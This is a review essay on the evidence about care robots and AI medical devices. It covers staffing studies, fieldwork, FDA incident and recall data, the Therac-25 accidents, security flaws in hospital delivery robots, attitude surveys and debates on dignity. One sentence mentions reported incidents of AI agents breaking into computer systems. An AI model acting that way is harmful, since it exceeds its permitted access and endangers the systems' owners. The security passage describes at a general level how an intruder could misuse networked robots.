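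Twelve extra care workers is a surprisingly large response to machines with a subsidy of $1,000 each. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the conventional comparison underestimated the effect because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That is possible, but the division also magnifies any other difference between prefectures, tenfold in the example above. The researchers checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. They also had no data on hours worked, so some homes may have replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers.

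The results have changed between versions, too. In a summary for a talk at Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, Eggleston and Lee reported, from the same kind of subsidy data, little effect on overall staffing but higher turnover among regular care workers. The paper appeared in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026. In its announcement, Stanford University (2026) wrote that robots help with labour shortages without necessarily lowering the quality of care. But the main analysis measured staffing, revenue and retention, and the researchers inferred quality from those. The 2020 and 2022 surveys are the better source on what happened to residents, although they can't separate the effects of the robots from those of the management.

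### The work that robots add

Fieldwork can show how carers use robots day to day, which surveys of managers don't. James Wright, an anthropologist, spent 18 months between 2016 and 2020 on fieldwork in Japan, partly in a care home that he calls Sakura. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) reviews the resulting book. Wright found that each robot increased the work of front-line carers, who had to fetch, set up and look after it.

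Hug, a lifting robot, was meant to protect carers' backs. Before every lift, somebody had to move it to the resident. It was too large for some rooms and corridors, where it held up everyone else, and it didn't suit every body type. Carers and residents usually joked and gossiped during a transfer, and Hug gave them less chance to do so. Some carers felt that it was disrespectful to residents and devalued carers' skill.

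Wright also describes a resident with dementia, Ito, who became devoted to Paro, a robotic toy seal. She wanted to eat with it and took it to her room, and she talked to people less. Some staff thought Paro was good for her, while others feared that it was making her dementia worse. Hundt objects that the book includes little about what Ito herself wanted, and that time alone with the seal may have been a relief from a noisy home. This is a good objection, and it also applies to incident reporting, because it can be hard for an observer to tell whether a resident is becoming isolated or enjoying some peace.

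Other fieldwork on lifting equipment had better results. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites earlier work by the same group in which carers who had used transfer equipment for a long time spoke to the resident more often, and both smiled more. That research was also small. Perhaps staff need months to get used to such a machine and Sakura's gave up too soon, or perhaps Hug was clumsily designed.

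The same paper mentions a report that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic care equipment did not seem to be using it effectively. This makes the large surveys harder to interpret, because a home that owns a robot but doesn't use it may still count as an adopter. Its residents' falls and pressure ulcers would then be counted with those from homes that do use robots.

Upkeep may also take time away from residents. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a systematic review, describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which nurses who put more effort into keeping robots running reported more time pressure. The association was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. The review also describes a study by Chang and colleagues in which nurses were more satisfied with their jobs when they felt that robots let them concentrate on nursing. Both results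 could hold in the same hospital, depending on how often the robot breaks down.

*Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* reports that Canadian staff thought a robot for residents' personal communication could reduce their workload, but short-staffed units had no time to maintain it or deal with its faults. The homes with the worst staff shortages may therefore be the least able to use a robot safely. *Living with a robot at home* describes Canadian care homes where a relative had to start each call and steer the robot from a personal device, which required a stable internet connection.

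Most of Wright's fieldwork is now more than six years old, and robots have improved. But De Togni (May 2026), a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, similarly argued in *Même au Japon, les robots sont encore loin d'être des soignants* that after decades of investment robots still struggle with the unpredictable side of human care.

### Why the FDA's incident reports do not give rates

Serious injuries are too rare for most field studies to detect, so regulators collect reports from anyone who notices one. The FDA publishes reports about medical devices in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

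A manufacturer must report to the agency when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries, in most cases to the manufacturer. Doctors, patients and relatives may report voluntarily. The duty on facilities does not cover doctors' offices, where IDx-DR is often used to examine eyes, or private homes, where people wear insulin pumps.

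An incident report does not establish that the device caused the harm. One event can also produce several reports, for instance if a patient, her hospital and the manufacturer each submit one. Many other events are never reported. For example, if a program misses a patient's eye disease, a specialist may diagnose it a year later without knowing that software had analysed images of her retina.

The biggest gap in MAUDE is the denominator, how much people used each device. Suppose one pump has 200 reports from ten million days of use and another has 20 from 50,000 days. The first has one report per 50,000 days and the second has one per 2,500, so the pump with fewer reports looks 20 times worse. MAUDE also doesn't show what share of problems people report. If users of the first pump reported only a tenth of their problems and users of the second reported all of theirs, the second pump's true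 rate would be only twice the first's.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined MAUDE reports for roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. Having few or no reports doesn't show that the other devices were harmless. The reporting form covers malfunctions, and a program that becomes less accurate because a clinic's patients have changed hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, so nobody files a report. Babic and colleagues judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing the safety of such devices.

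MAUDE is still useful for spotting possible problems. If three hospitals report the same unusual failure in one month, investigators know what to look for, even if they can't tell how common it is.

### Recalls

In a recall, a company corrects a device or removes it from use because it breaks the rules or could cause harm. For software, this often means an update. Recall rates can be calculated more reliably than incident rates, because the FDA lists the devices it has authorised.

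*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, or about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. The most common reason, in 109 recalls, was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalls involved products with no reported clinical validation.

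The timing suggests that many faults could have been found before sale. It doesn't prove that a clinical study would have found them, since the makers who skipped validation may have differed in other ways. The figures may also include recalls unrelated to AI, because the FDA's list includes whole scanners with an AI function, and a company may recall a scanner because of a loose part. A device with no recalls may be safe, or it may have few users and a maker who does little to look for faults.

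Two recalls of diabetes equipment show that harm can start outside the program that makes the decisions. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app for its insulin pump. The pump runs the Control-IQ dosing program. The app kept crashing and restarting, and its repeated communication with the pump drained the pump's battery, which could shut the pump down and stop insulin delivery. By mid-April, the company had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. The randomised trial of Control-IQ could not have revealed this fault, because an app update introduced it years later.

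In the second recall, in November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low. It had received 736 reports of serious adverse events worldwide and seven reports of deaths that might be connected with the fault. A wearer who trusts a false low reading may eat unnecessary sugar or skip a needed insulin dose. An automated insulin delivery system can also respond to a false low reading by cutting the dose.

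About three million of the affected sensors had gone to the United States, where Abbott counted 57 of the serious events. That is one reported event for every 53,000 sensors, but it isn't the risk from a faulty sensor, because only some of the three million were faulty, some were never worn, and illnesses would have gone uncounted if nobody linked them to the sensor.

### Few published accidents with care robots

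There are very few published accounts of care robots injuring people in 2025 and 2026. Most public information about these robots concerns launches, orders and pilot projects. Much more has been published about accidents with medical software and diabetes devices, and about incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems.

These robots may have hurt few people, since most of them carry boxes or monitor beds. But injuries may also go unrecorded. A delivery robot is usually not a medical device, so nobody has to tell the FDA if it knocks over a visitor. American employers must report certain severe injuries to the workplace safety regulator, but this rule covers workers, not patients. A care home may treat a collision as an ordinary fall, and a resident with dementia may be unable to explain that a robot bumped into her.

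If nobody had been seriously hurt in Moxi's 1.25 million deliveries, the rule of three would put the rate of serious injuries below about one in 400,000. But the company's figure counts deliveries, not injuries. For robots that lift, dress or feed people outside a laboratory, there isn't even a comparable count of uses. The record is so thin that these robots could be very safe, or moderately dangerous without anyone having tracked them.

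### Therac-25

Even when counts are missing, a thorough investigation of a single accident can show how a machine comes to hurt someone. The best-known case in medicine is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, at least three of whom died as a result. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

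The machine had two main modes. In one, it treated the patient directly with a weak electron beam spread by magnets. In the other, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The danger was that the strong beam might fire without the target in place.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks (separate circuits and mechanical devices) that physically prevented this combination. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it carried over from earlier models.

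In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she needed "e" for electrons. She was experienced, and she moved the cursor back and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the radiation therapy machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register changes made during that time, so the screen showed the electron treatment while part of the machine was still set for X-rays.

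The beam fired and the machine paused. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again. By then the patient was trying to get off the table, but the operator could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads (an older unit of radiation dose). Later estimates put the dose he received at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months later.

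Pressing "P" was ordinary practice in the clinic. The Therac-25 stopped often, usually for trivial reasons, and operators could continue with a single key up to five times before a full restart was required. A therapist elsewhere reported about 40 dose-rate warnings on some days. After hundreds of harmless stops, operators had learned to treat a stop as meaningless. The supervisor of a care robot that made a protective stop for every trailing blanket could develop the same habit.

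AECL's engineers tested the machine after the accident and could not reproduce the fault. Less than a month later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The operator and the clinic's physicist then practised until they could trigger the error message at will. It depended on typing speed, and the engineers had typed too slowly to trigger it.

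Investigators later found the same programming error in the Therac-20, where hardware interlocks had stopped the beam and blown a fuse, inconveniencing staff but not harming patients. The older machine had a good record because its hardware kept software errors from harming patients, but that record had seemed to show that the software was sound. A care robot's good record under close supervision could mislead in the same way.

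AECL's 1983 hazard analysis used a fault tree but excluded software errors. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Nobody had established that the switch caused the overdose, and the figure was based on the wrong fault.

Reporting also failed, so each clinic began its investigation without knowing about earlier accidents. When the physicist in Tyler asked AECL about similar accidents, the company said it knew of none, although it had already heard about two. American hospitals had no duty to report such events until Congress introduced one in 1990.

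### Security flaws in a delivery fleet

An attacker can also use a networked robot to cause harm deliberately, whereas nobody meant to harm the patients in Tyler. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) compares robots with voice assistants such as Alexa. An intruder who gets into either can steal private information, but a robot can also move, so the intruder might alter the commands on their way to its motors or feed its sensors false data about the room.

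Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and linen around hospitals, open doors and call lifts. In April 2022, Cynerio, which sells security products to hospitals, disclosed five flaws in the central software that manages the robots. The worst could have let an intruder with no password take control of the robots. Cynerio warned that someone could have used them to watch patients through the cameras, block corridors and lifts, disrupt medicine deliveries or run into people. Aethon released fixes before the disclosure, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

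Cynerio had a commercial interest in making the danger sound serious, and its list describes what an intruder might have done. But a US government agency published its own advisory on the flaws and rated the worst near the top of the standard severity scale.

Because the weakness was in the server, an intruder could have affected every robot in the building at once. A hospital that estimated its risk from years of separate, minor breakdowns would have missed this. A hazard table might also have omitted it. SHARD's guide word "commission" covers a robot that moves without a valid command, but analysts usually look for an accidental cause, such as a mistaken click, and choose a protection to match, such as an on-screen confirmation. That protection does little against an intruder who can also confirm the command.

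Some protections work against both software faults and intruders. An intruder on the server can't switch off a bumper or force limit that has its own circuit and takes no commands from the network, just as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks worked regardless of what its software did. These protections don't safeguard patients' privacy, however, and a robot parked across a corridor could still delay a resuscitation team without touching anyone.

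## Surveys, interviews and judgements of imagined cases

Field studies and incident reports cover only machines that somebody has already bought. Before a hospital chooses a machine, researchers can find out what people would accept by interviewing nurses and patients, showing them videos of robots, or describing an imagined case and asking what should happen. The answers can show which tasks staff would hand over, what patients would refuse and where the two groups disagree, but not whether a robot is safe.

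### What nurses and doctors would hand over

For *Clinicians’ Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation* (2025), Song, Sridhar and colleagues interviewed seven nurses, six physicians and two advanced practice providers from intensive care units in the southeastern United States. The 15 clinicians named 78 tasks that a robot might help with. Fifty involved direct care, such as repositioning a patient, and 19 involved indirect care, such as delivering supplies or cleaning.

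Each clinician also ranked the seven tasks most suitable for a robot. Routine tasks, including responding to the call button, checking glucose and moving a patient up the bed, ranked near the top, while adjusting a ventilator ranked lower. One nurse explained that monitors are often wrong, so nurses learn to treat the patient rather than the monitor. Song and colleagues add that repositioning a patient isn't always routine, because the patient may have a chest tube, a drain or a pressure wound.

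One clinician's suggestion was enough to put a task on the list of 78, so a task's inclusion isn't evidence of wide support. The study found no significant difference between the professions (p = 0.22), but this is weak evidence that they agree. The test compared how often each group raised each theme, not whether they approved of it, and with so few people it could easily have missed a real difference.

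Nurses in Istanbul drew firmer limits. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two hospitals between April and June 2026. The groups discussed five imagined cases, including one about robotic care and one in which an AI program gave a persuasive but misleading recommendation.

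The nurses welcomed help with documentation, transport, dose calculations and heavy physical work, as long as they stayed in control. They objected to robots giving medicines, touching patients unsupervised or entering a room without a nurse. Several of these limits were stricter for children, because a small error could kill a child. The nurses disagreed about some limits. One was happy for a robot to help her with patient care if it asked first, while another wanted nurses to do everything that involved physical contact.

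The questions probably explain some of the contrast with the American study. Clinicians are more likely to list many uses when asked what a robot could do, and to set limits when asked to discuss risky cases. A hospital could therefore get an encouraging or a discouraging answer from the same staff, depending on which question it asked.

The Istanbul nurses also said they would check an AI recommendation against the patient's condition before acting on it. That is good practice, but the nurses in the German wound experiment often accepted wrong recommendations. It is easier to be vigilant in a discussion of an hour or more than on a busy shift, and a nurse may not want to admit in front of colleagues that she would simply follow the machine. Thirty-five of the 38 nurses had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care. Sengul and colleagues accept that the study records nurses'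 expectations rather than their actual behaviour.

### Trust as something a hospital arranges

*Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026) reports interviews with 16 nurses from four general medical wards in Singapore, conducted between October 2023 and June 2024. All were women aged 21 to 32, and all but one had five years' experience or less. Their hospital had tried robots in small pilots and demonstrations but did not use them routinely.

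These nurses hoped that robots would lift heavy patients, fetch water and find information quickly. They also worried about malfunctions, about relying on the robot too much and about losing parts of their own role. One asked whether it would be "a helping hand or extra workload", which was a sensible question because robots made extra work for carers in Wright's fieldwork in Japan. Some also asked whether a robot would do enough to justify its price, a question that researchers often leave to managers.

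The nurses wanted training during working hours, a gradual introduction, quick technical support and a way to override the robot. Tan and colleagues conclude from this that trust depends on governance as well as personal attitude. The hospital has to limit the robot's tasks, decide who maintains it, and plan what staff should do when it breaks down. This is the researchers' interpretation, but it fits what the nurses asked for. Nurses have good reason to distrust a robot if nobody answers the phone when it stops in a doorway at night, and fixing such problems is more useful than persuading staff to be less suspicious.

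### High approval, lower intention

Larger samples allow researchers to compare types of robot. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), 298 people who reported working in or having links to healthcare watched videos of four robots and rated each on seven-point scales. Of these, 152 lived in the United States and 146 in Mexico or Chile.

| What the robot does | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
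|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Helps patients into bed | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Helps patients walk | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The Latin American group liked the robots more but was less likely to expect to use them. The survey measured intention with questions about whether participants intended or expected to use the robot within the next 12 or 24 months. A nurse in Chile may admire a walking robot but know that her hospital can't afford one, so the lower scores may reflect budgets as much as reluctance. Participants in Mexico and Chile also tended to discuss fairness in terms of who could afford the machines, while those in the United States more often mentioned biased algorithms.

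Londoño and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on the task. The differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of robot accounting for 0.3% to 1.6% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. Participants gave their highest ethical ratings to the walking robot, an exoskeleton strapped to the patient's body, and lower ones to the robot that lifts patients into bed and the one that only measures vital signs. An objection to physical contact alone therefore doesn't explain the ratings. Perhaps participants saw the exoskeleton as giving patients some independence, whereas patients have to submit to being lifted.

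A short video is unlikely to show the robot breaking down or blocking a corridor, so participants who gave high ratings may have been rating a machine that works perfectly. One participant still noticed that a nurse would have to watch the lifting robot throughout a slow transfer, and so could lose time on a ward with many patients. Even staff who approve of a robot may leave it in storage, as seems to have happened in many Japanese facilities.

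### Who would take the blame

Participants in several of these studies raised the question of blame. In Londoño and colleagues' survey, one asked who would be at fault if a delivery robot took the wrong drugs to the wrong room. Another, thinking of a failed transfer, listed the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer, and a third added the therapist and the programmer. They wanted responsibility settled before the robot arrived.

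The Istanbul nurses mostly assumed that they would be blamed. One said that if nurses followed a recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm, "the fault is ours". Another argued that decisions should not be left to AI because it could not bear responsibility for them. This helps to explain why they insisted on control, since a nurse who expects to answer for a robot's mistakes has a strong reason not to let it work in a room without her.

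These comments show that staff worry about blame, but not how they would divide it. To measure that, researchers would have to describe several versions of the same injury, changing only one detail, such as whether the nurse had approved the movement or whether the manufacturer had known about the fault. Participants could then assign a share of the blame to each party. The results would show what people think is fair, which may differ from what a court would decide. They would not settle whether some harms leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fairly to blame.

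### When a resident says no

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot that would remind nursing home residents about therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. They recruited five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders at one home. In interviews, participants described what mattered to them at each of six steps, then chose the three most important values for each step from 14 cards.

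Competence came up more often than any other value. Everyone worried about residents falling during the walks. One therapist wanted a robot that residents could lean on if they felt dizzy, which happens very often on these walks. This would be hard to achieve, since the German robot HoLLiE could bear only about 20 kilograms on its arms.

The groups differed most over how the robot should respond to refusal. Carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted it to encourage a reluctant resident before giving up, but the residents did not ask for this. One therapist said that staff usually try at least twice, then judge whether another sentence or two might help, and doubted that a robot could pick up the nuances. All the groups agreed that the final decision belonged to the resident.

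They agreed less about what should happen after therapy. Some residents wanted to walk back alone, one of them so as not to "burden" the robot. A carer objected that some residents can't judge the danger and that staff might not be able to find them afterwards, so safety should come first. Both positions are reasonable, and the right answer probably varies from one resident to the next, so a single setting for the whole home would not suit everyone.

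People also disagreed about privacy. Residents were generally willing to let the robot chat about their hobbies and former jobs, but all three relatives objected to it using information about the family. One resident was satisfied if the robot knocked and came in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. Designers can accommodate these preferences fairly easily if they know about them, but if they don't ask, they might assume that knocking is enough.

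Zhong and Schmiedel also describe an earlier study in which Kim and co-authors asked carers and medical staff to judge two imagined dilemmas. In one, an older person ignored a robot's reminders to take medicine, and the two groups reached similar decisions. In the other, a robot used a camera to watch for falls in the bathroom, and the person asked it to stop filming. Medical staff gave more weight to dignity and wanted the robot to respect the request at once, while carers considered observation necessary for their job, even if it infringed on the person's dignity.

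The split is probably because carers are the ones who find someone on the bathroom floor. The designers responded with software that analyses the movement of a person's joints instead of storing the camera's pictures. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because someone who says "stop" may object to being watched at all.

Ignoring a reminder is also a mild form of refusal. The robot can repeat the reminder or call a nurse, but it can't make the person take the medicine. People might judge the case very differently if the robot could give the medicine by force, so their answers about reminders shouldn't be taken as consent to anything stronger.

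### Housework, baths and the under-30s

*Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) surveyed 217 adults, mostly in the Lisbon area, about the tasks they would like a robot to do. The table gives some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the house | 4.19 |
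| Helping with shopping | 3.62 |
| Taking care of medication | 2.92 |
| Helping during meals | 2.81 |
| Keeping the person company | 2.53 |
| Helping with dressing | 2.52 |
| Helping with bathing | 2.27 |
| Using the phone on the person's behalf | 2.13 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that people accept robots more readily for household tasks than for intimate care. This is broadly right, but the lowest score went to making phone calls, which involves no undressing or touching. People may also dislike handing over tasks they consider part of their social life. The abstract lists managing medication among the more acceptable tasks, though the average rating for that task was slightly below neutral.

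Respondents were also more positive about companion robots for other people than for themselves. They tended to agree that a robot could help people who were lonely or lived alone (3.51), but not that they would like one for their own company. A care home that asked visitors whether residents would benefit from a companion robot could get a misleadingly positive answer.

The youngest adults were the most uneasy. When rating how scary they found robots, those aged 18 to 29 averaged 3.51, compared with 2.72 among those aged 46 to 61 and 2.27 among those aged 62 or over. For help with bathing, the youngest group averaged 1.92 and the oldest 2.93, which is close to neutral. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that older people think more practically because they can imagine needing the help.

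The sample weakens this comparison. The youngest group made up 57% of respondents and came mainly from university courses in healthcare, marketing and hospitality, while only 26 people were 62 or over. The researchers did not aim for a sample representative of Portugal. Because the averages mostly reflect young people's answers, the table probably understates how willing the people closest to needing care would be. But most respondents had never dealt with such a robot, and the 26 oldest, who could fill in an online questionnaire, may be healthier than people who need help bathing.

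Findings on appearance also differed between studies. The Portuguese respondents most often chose Nadine, a robot that closely resembles a woman, and about half of the oldest group preferred it for personal care. The American intensive care clinicians were less comfortable with humanoid robots that express emotions than with plainer machines. Both preferences could be sincere, since the Portuguese respondents were choosing a helper for themselves and the clinicians were choosing equipment for a ward.

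### A blood-drawing robot without a needle

Dark Daily reports that 86% of patients in an American study were willing to use the blood-drawing robot Aletta. CLP, a trade magazine for laboratories, reports that the data were collected at Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. According to the study's registration, Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device*, participants encountered a "non-functional, non-invasive only version" of the machine, so no needle went into anyone's arm.

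The study can therefore show that the machine's appearance doesn't put most people off, which is useful for designing its casing, but it can't show how they would feel as the needle approached or whether they would come back after a failed attempt.

"Willing" may also include people who had no preference. The Medical Futurist reports that 86% of patients in Vitestro's most recent survey either preferred Aletta or had no preference, though it isn't certain that this was the Mayo survey. The company's Dutch trial produced a similar total. Dark Daily reports that 82% of those patients would prefer the robot or were open to it. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, 46.8% preferred the robot and 34.9% had no preference, which also adds up to about 82%.

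The Dutch result is better evidence, even though the percentage is lower, because these patients answered after the robot had inserted a needle. Fewer than half preferred the robot. The patients had also agreed to join the trial, so people who dislike the idea of a robot with a needle were probably underrepresented.

An earlier survey of the general public found much less enthusiasm. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that in a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, about 42% thought a robot would be somewhat or extremely useful for drawing blood, 39% for placing a drip and 76% for measuring vital signs. This survey asked the public whether a robot would be useful, while the other asked patients whether they would use a particular machine. People can be willing to use something without seeing much point in it, so the gap between 42% and 86% does not mean that acceptance has doubled.

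### People who can't answer the questionnaire

Health workers in Londoño and colleagues' survey were often sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, because patients there might not understand what the machine was and could be frightened or hurt. The American clinicians had the same concern about patients with delirium, a sudden confusion that is common in intensive care. In both studies, these concerns came from staff rather than from the patients themselves.

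Surveys and interviews also easily leave out people with advanced dementia. Someone who has trouble following a conversation can't complete an online questionnaire, and would struggle to choose three values from 14 cards and explain why. But people with advanced dementia may be among the first to encounter a care robot, and they are less able than most to stop it.

Relatives or carers can answer for residents, but they may want different things from the robot. In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, two of the relatives wanted the robot to show some authority so that residents would follow it, whereas residents associated respect with being allowed to make their own decisions. If only the relatives had taken part, the designers might have built a more insistent robot.

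It would be better to let people with dementia meet the robot briefly, with a familiar carer present, and record whether they move towards it, turn away or become agitated. Zhong and Schmiedel did something similar with three residents, who saw a real robot demonstrate parts of the planned task before discussing it. Reactions can be hard to interpret, as shown by the disagreement over the Japanese resident who became devoted to a robotic seal. But if a resident pulls her arm away each time the robot approaches, staff can tell without a questionnaire that they should stop.

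## Ethical argument: dignity, consent and responsibility

Surveys and trials cannot settle whether a care home wrongs a resident by leaving her washing to a machine, or who should answer to her if the machine injures her. People can agree that most residents would accept a washing robot and that it seldom hurts anyone, and still disagree about both questions. The data do matter, because several of the arguments rest on factual claims about staffing, human contact or how predictable machines are.

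### Care as a relationship

In *In the hands of machines* (2006), philosopher Robert Sparrow and aged care consultant Linda Sparrow argued that robots cannot care for anyone. They divided the work into physical services, such as lifting and washing, and emotional labour, such as conversation and comfort. The same carer often provides both at once. For many frail people, whoever washes them or cleans their room is the only person they regularly talk to, so a robot that takes over the washing also removes the conversation. Wright saw something like this in Japan with the lifting robot Hug.

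Sparrow and Sparrow argue that a more talkative robot would not solve the problem. Caring for someone includes taking her hand or shedding tears for her, and these responses only make sense from a being that shares her frailty and knows what it is to die. They accept that robot carers with real feelings would be fine, but consider such robots very unlikely. Until they exist, a resident who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, and a designer who tries to produce that feeling is deceiving her. She may be happier as a result, but most people want real friends, and a false belief doesn't give them any.

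Some nursing theories also treat the human relationship as essential. Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues (2021), in *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*, cite Virginia Henderson, who wrote that a nurse has to get inside the patient's skin to "supplement his strength, will or knowledge according to his needs". They doubt that a robot could do this. However, a robot can supplement a patient's strength, so Henderson's description seems to allow for a machine that lifts patients while a nurse does the rest.

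Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, tests the argument with a fictional nursing home staffed entirely by robots. Beds turn the residents, a machine bathes them, and robot companions keep them laughing. No one from outside has entered the building for five years. The residents are happy, but Sparrow thinks the home is a dystopia because they lack two goods that only people can provide. One is recognition, or being acknowledged as a particular person and a valued member of the community. The other is respect, or having one's aims count as much as anyone else's. He holds that even a resident with severe dementia is better off with these goods, whether or not she is aware of them.

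Sparrow argues that happiness isn't enough, because nobody would approve of strapping people to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy with morphine. This is convincing, but it doesn't prove that recognition matters more than safety, privacy or living at home. The fictional home also has no human contact, whereas most real proposals hand over a few tasks to robots. A reader could reject the home and still accept a robot that helps with one bath a day. Sparrow answers that the economics of care would push homes from this limited use of robots towards care without human contact.

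### Adding to carers or replacing them

Sparrow and Sparrow accept robots that lift and turn residents or carry trays, provided that the home doesn't cut its staff or the hours they spend on care, but they doubt that homes would keep to this condition. Staff accounted for 75% to 80% of running costs in Australian high-care homes, so managers under financial pressure would have a strong reason to replace them. Sparrow adds that any robot that meets a real need is doing something a person could do, so it could always be used to replace staff.

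The Japanese surveys partly test this prediction. Homes with robots had more staff, which counts against the claim that replacement is inevitable. But none of the surveys measured how long carers spent talking to residents, which could fall even if staff numbers rose. Recording the minutes of human contact before and after a robot arrives would not be difficult, and it would test the Sparrows' argument better than counting staff.

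Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, share many of these worries but reach a more permissive conclusion. They list six concerns: less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception, and how much control an older person should have over a robot. In their view, all six depend on how people use the robot. A robot that helps someone get to a social club could increase her contact with others, but it could also give her family an excuse to stay away.

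The concern about losing human contact draws on medical research, including a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. The study doesn't prove that loneliness causes dementia, since the early stages of the disease may lead people to withdraw. Even if loneliness has no effect on dementia, leaving someone alone all day is bad for them.

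Sharkey and Sharkey also question the argument about deception. People can enjoy treating a robot pet as if it were alive while knowing that it isn't, much as they enjoy a play. Some benefits don't depend on any illusion. Sharkey and Sharkey describe an 84-year-old man who talked much more to his children after he got a robotic dog, because it gave the family something to talk about. Deception is a smaller issue for robots that give physical care, but it is still relevant. Riba, a Japanese robot that lifts people out of bed, has the face of a teddy bear, and a resident with dementia might let it lift her because she takes it for something gentle.

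Van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing Robots for Care*, wants designers to address ethical questions before they build a robot. Her method, care-centred value-sensitive design, starts from the values of healthcare and the dignity of patients. Designers consider the setting, the task, the people involved and whether the robot assists a carer or replaces one. They then ask how the robot would affect four elements of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. Hug, a lifting robot, might score well on competence because it protects carers' backs, but badly on reciprocity if the resident has nobody to joke with during the lift.

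In later work, van Wynsberghe limits the method to robots that enter a care practice, so a designer first has to show that the task is a care practice. This may be hard to decide. Sparrow and Sparrow, for example, consider a cleaner's visit part of the resident's care, even though cleaning a floor looks like housework. Engineers also need help to apply these ideas. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis from an engineering faculty in Delft, Landuyt (2026) describes a significant disconnect between the technical logic of efficiency and what care requires of a relationship.

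The condition that a robot must not reduce human contact is also weak because it only compares the resident's contact with what she had before, which may have been very little. If carers already speak to her for only five minutes a day, a robot could leave those five minutes untouched and meet the condition while the home continued to neglect her. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest guidelines on how long people may be alone with a robot, which would help because a fixed limit doesn't depend on how little contact she had before.

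### Help that a person controls

Depending on staff can be humiliating too. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a British parliamentary report in which a woman describes visiting her husband in hospital. He was a very private man, and she found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she complained, the nurse told her not to worry because staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that he could summon to take him to the toilet would have spared him this.

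In this argument, independence means deciding how and when help comes. Disabled people in the independent living movement have long defined it this way. By that definition, someone who can't move her arms is independent if she directs whoever or whatever feeds her. One participant with a motor impairment had a similar sense of being in charge when using the feeding robot WAFFLE. Privacy is another reason to use a robot, and Sparrow concedes that some people may prefer a machine for bathing or dressing because they are embarrassed when another person does it.

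But he and Linda Sparrow had argued earlier that a machine's obedience isn't a full substitute for a person's. When a resident tells a cleaner where to put her chair and the cleaner agrees, someone has treated her wishes as important. A robot that moves the chair satisfies the wish without giving her that recognition. This difference is real, but it would have been little comfort to the man in hospital, who didn't get a bottle even though the people around him were capable of recognising his wishes.

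Sparrow also warns that people choose from the options they have and then adapt to them. A resident who prefers a robot to a rushed and irritable carer may be objecting to the staffing. One way to find out is to ask whether she would still want the robot if she could have a carer who was patient and whom she knew. If she says yes, it would be disrespectful to dismiss her preference as a reaction to poor staffing.

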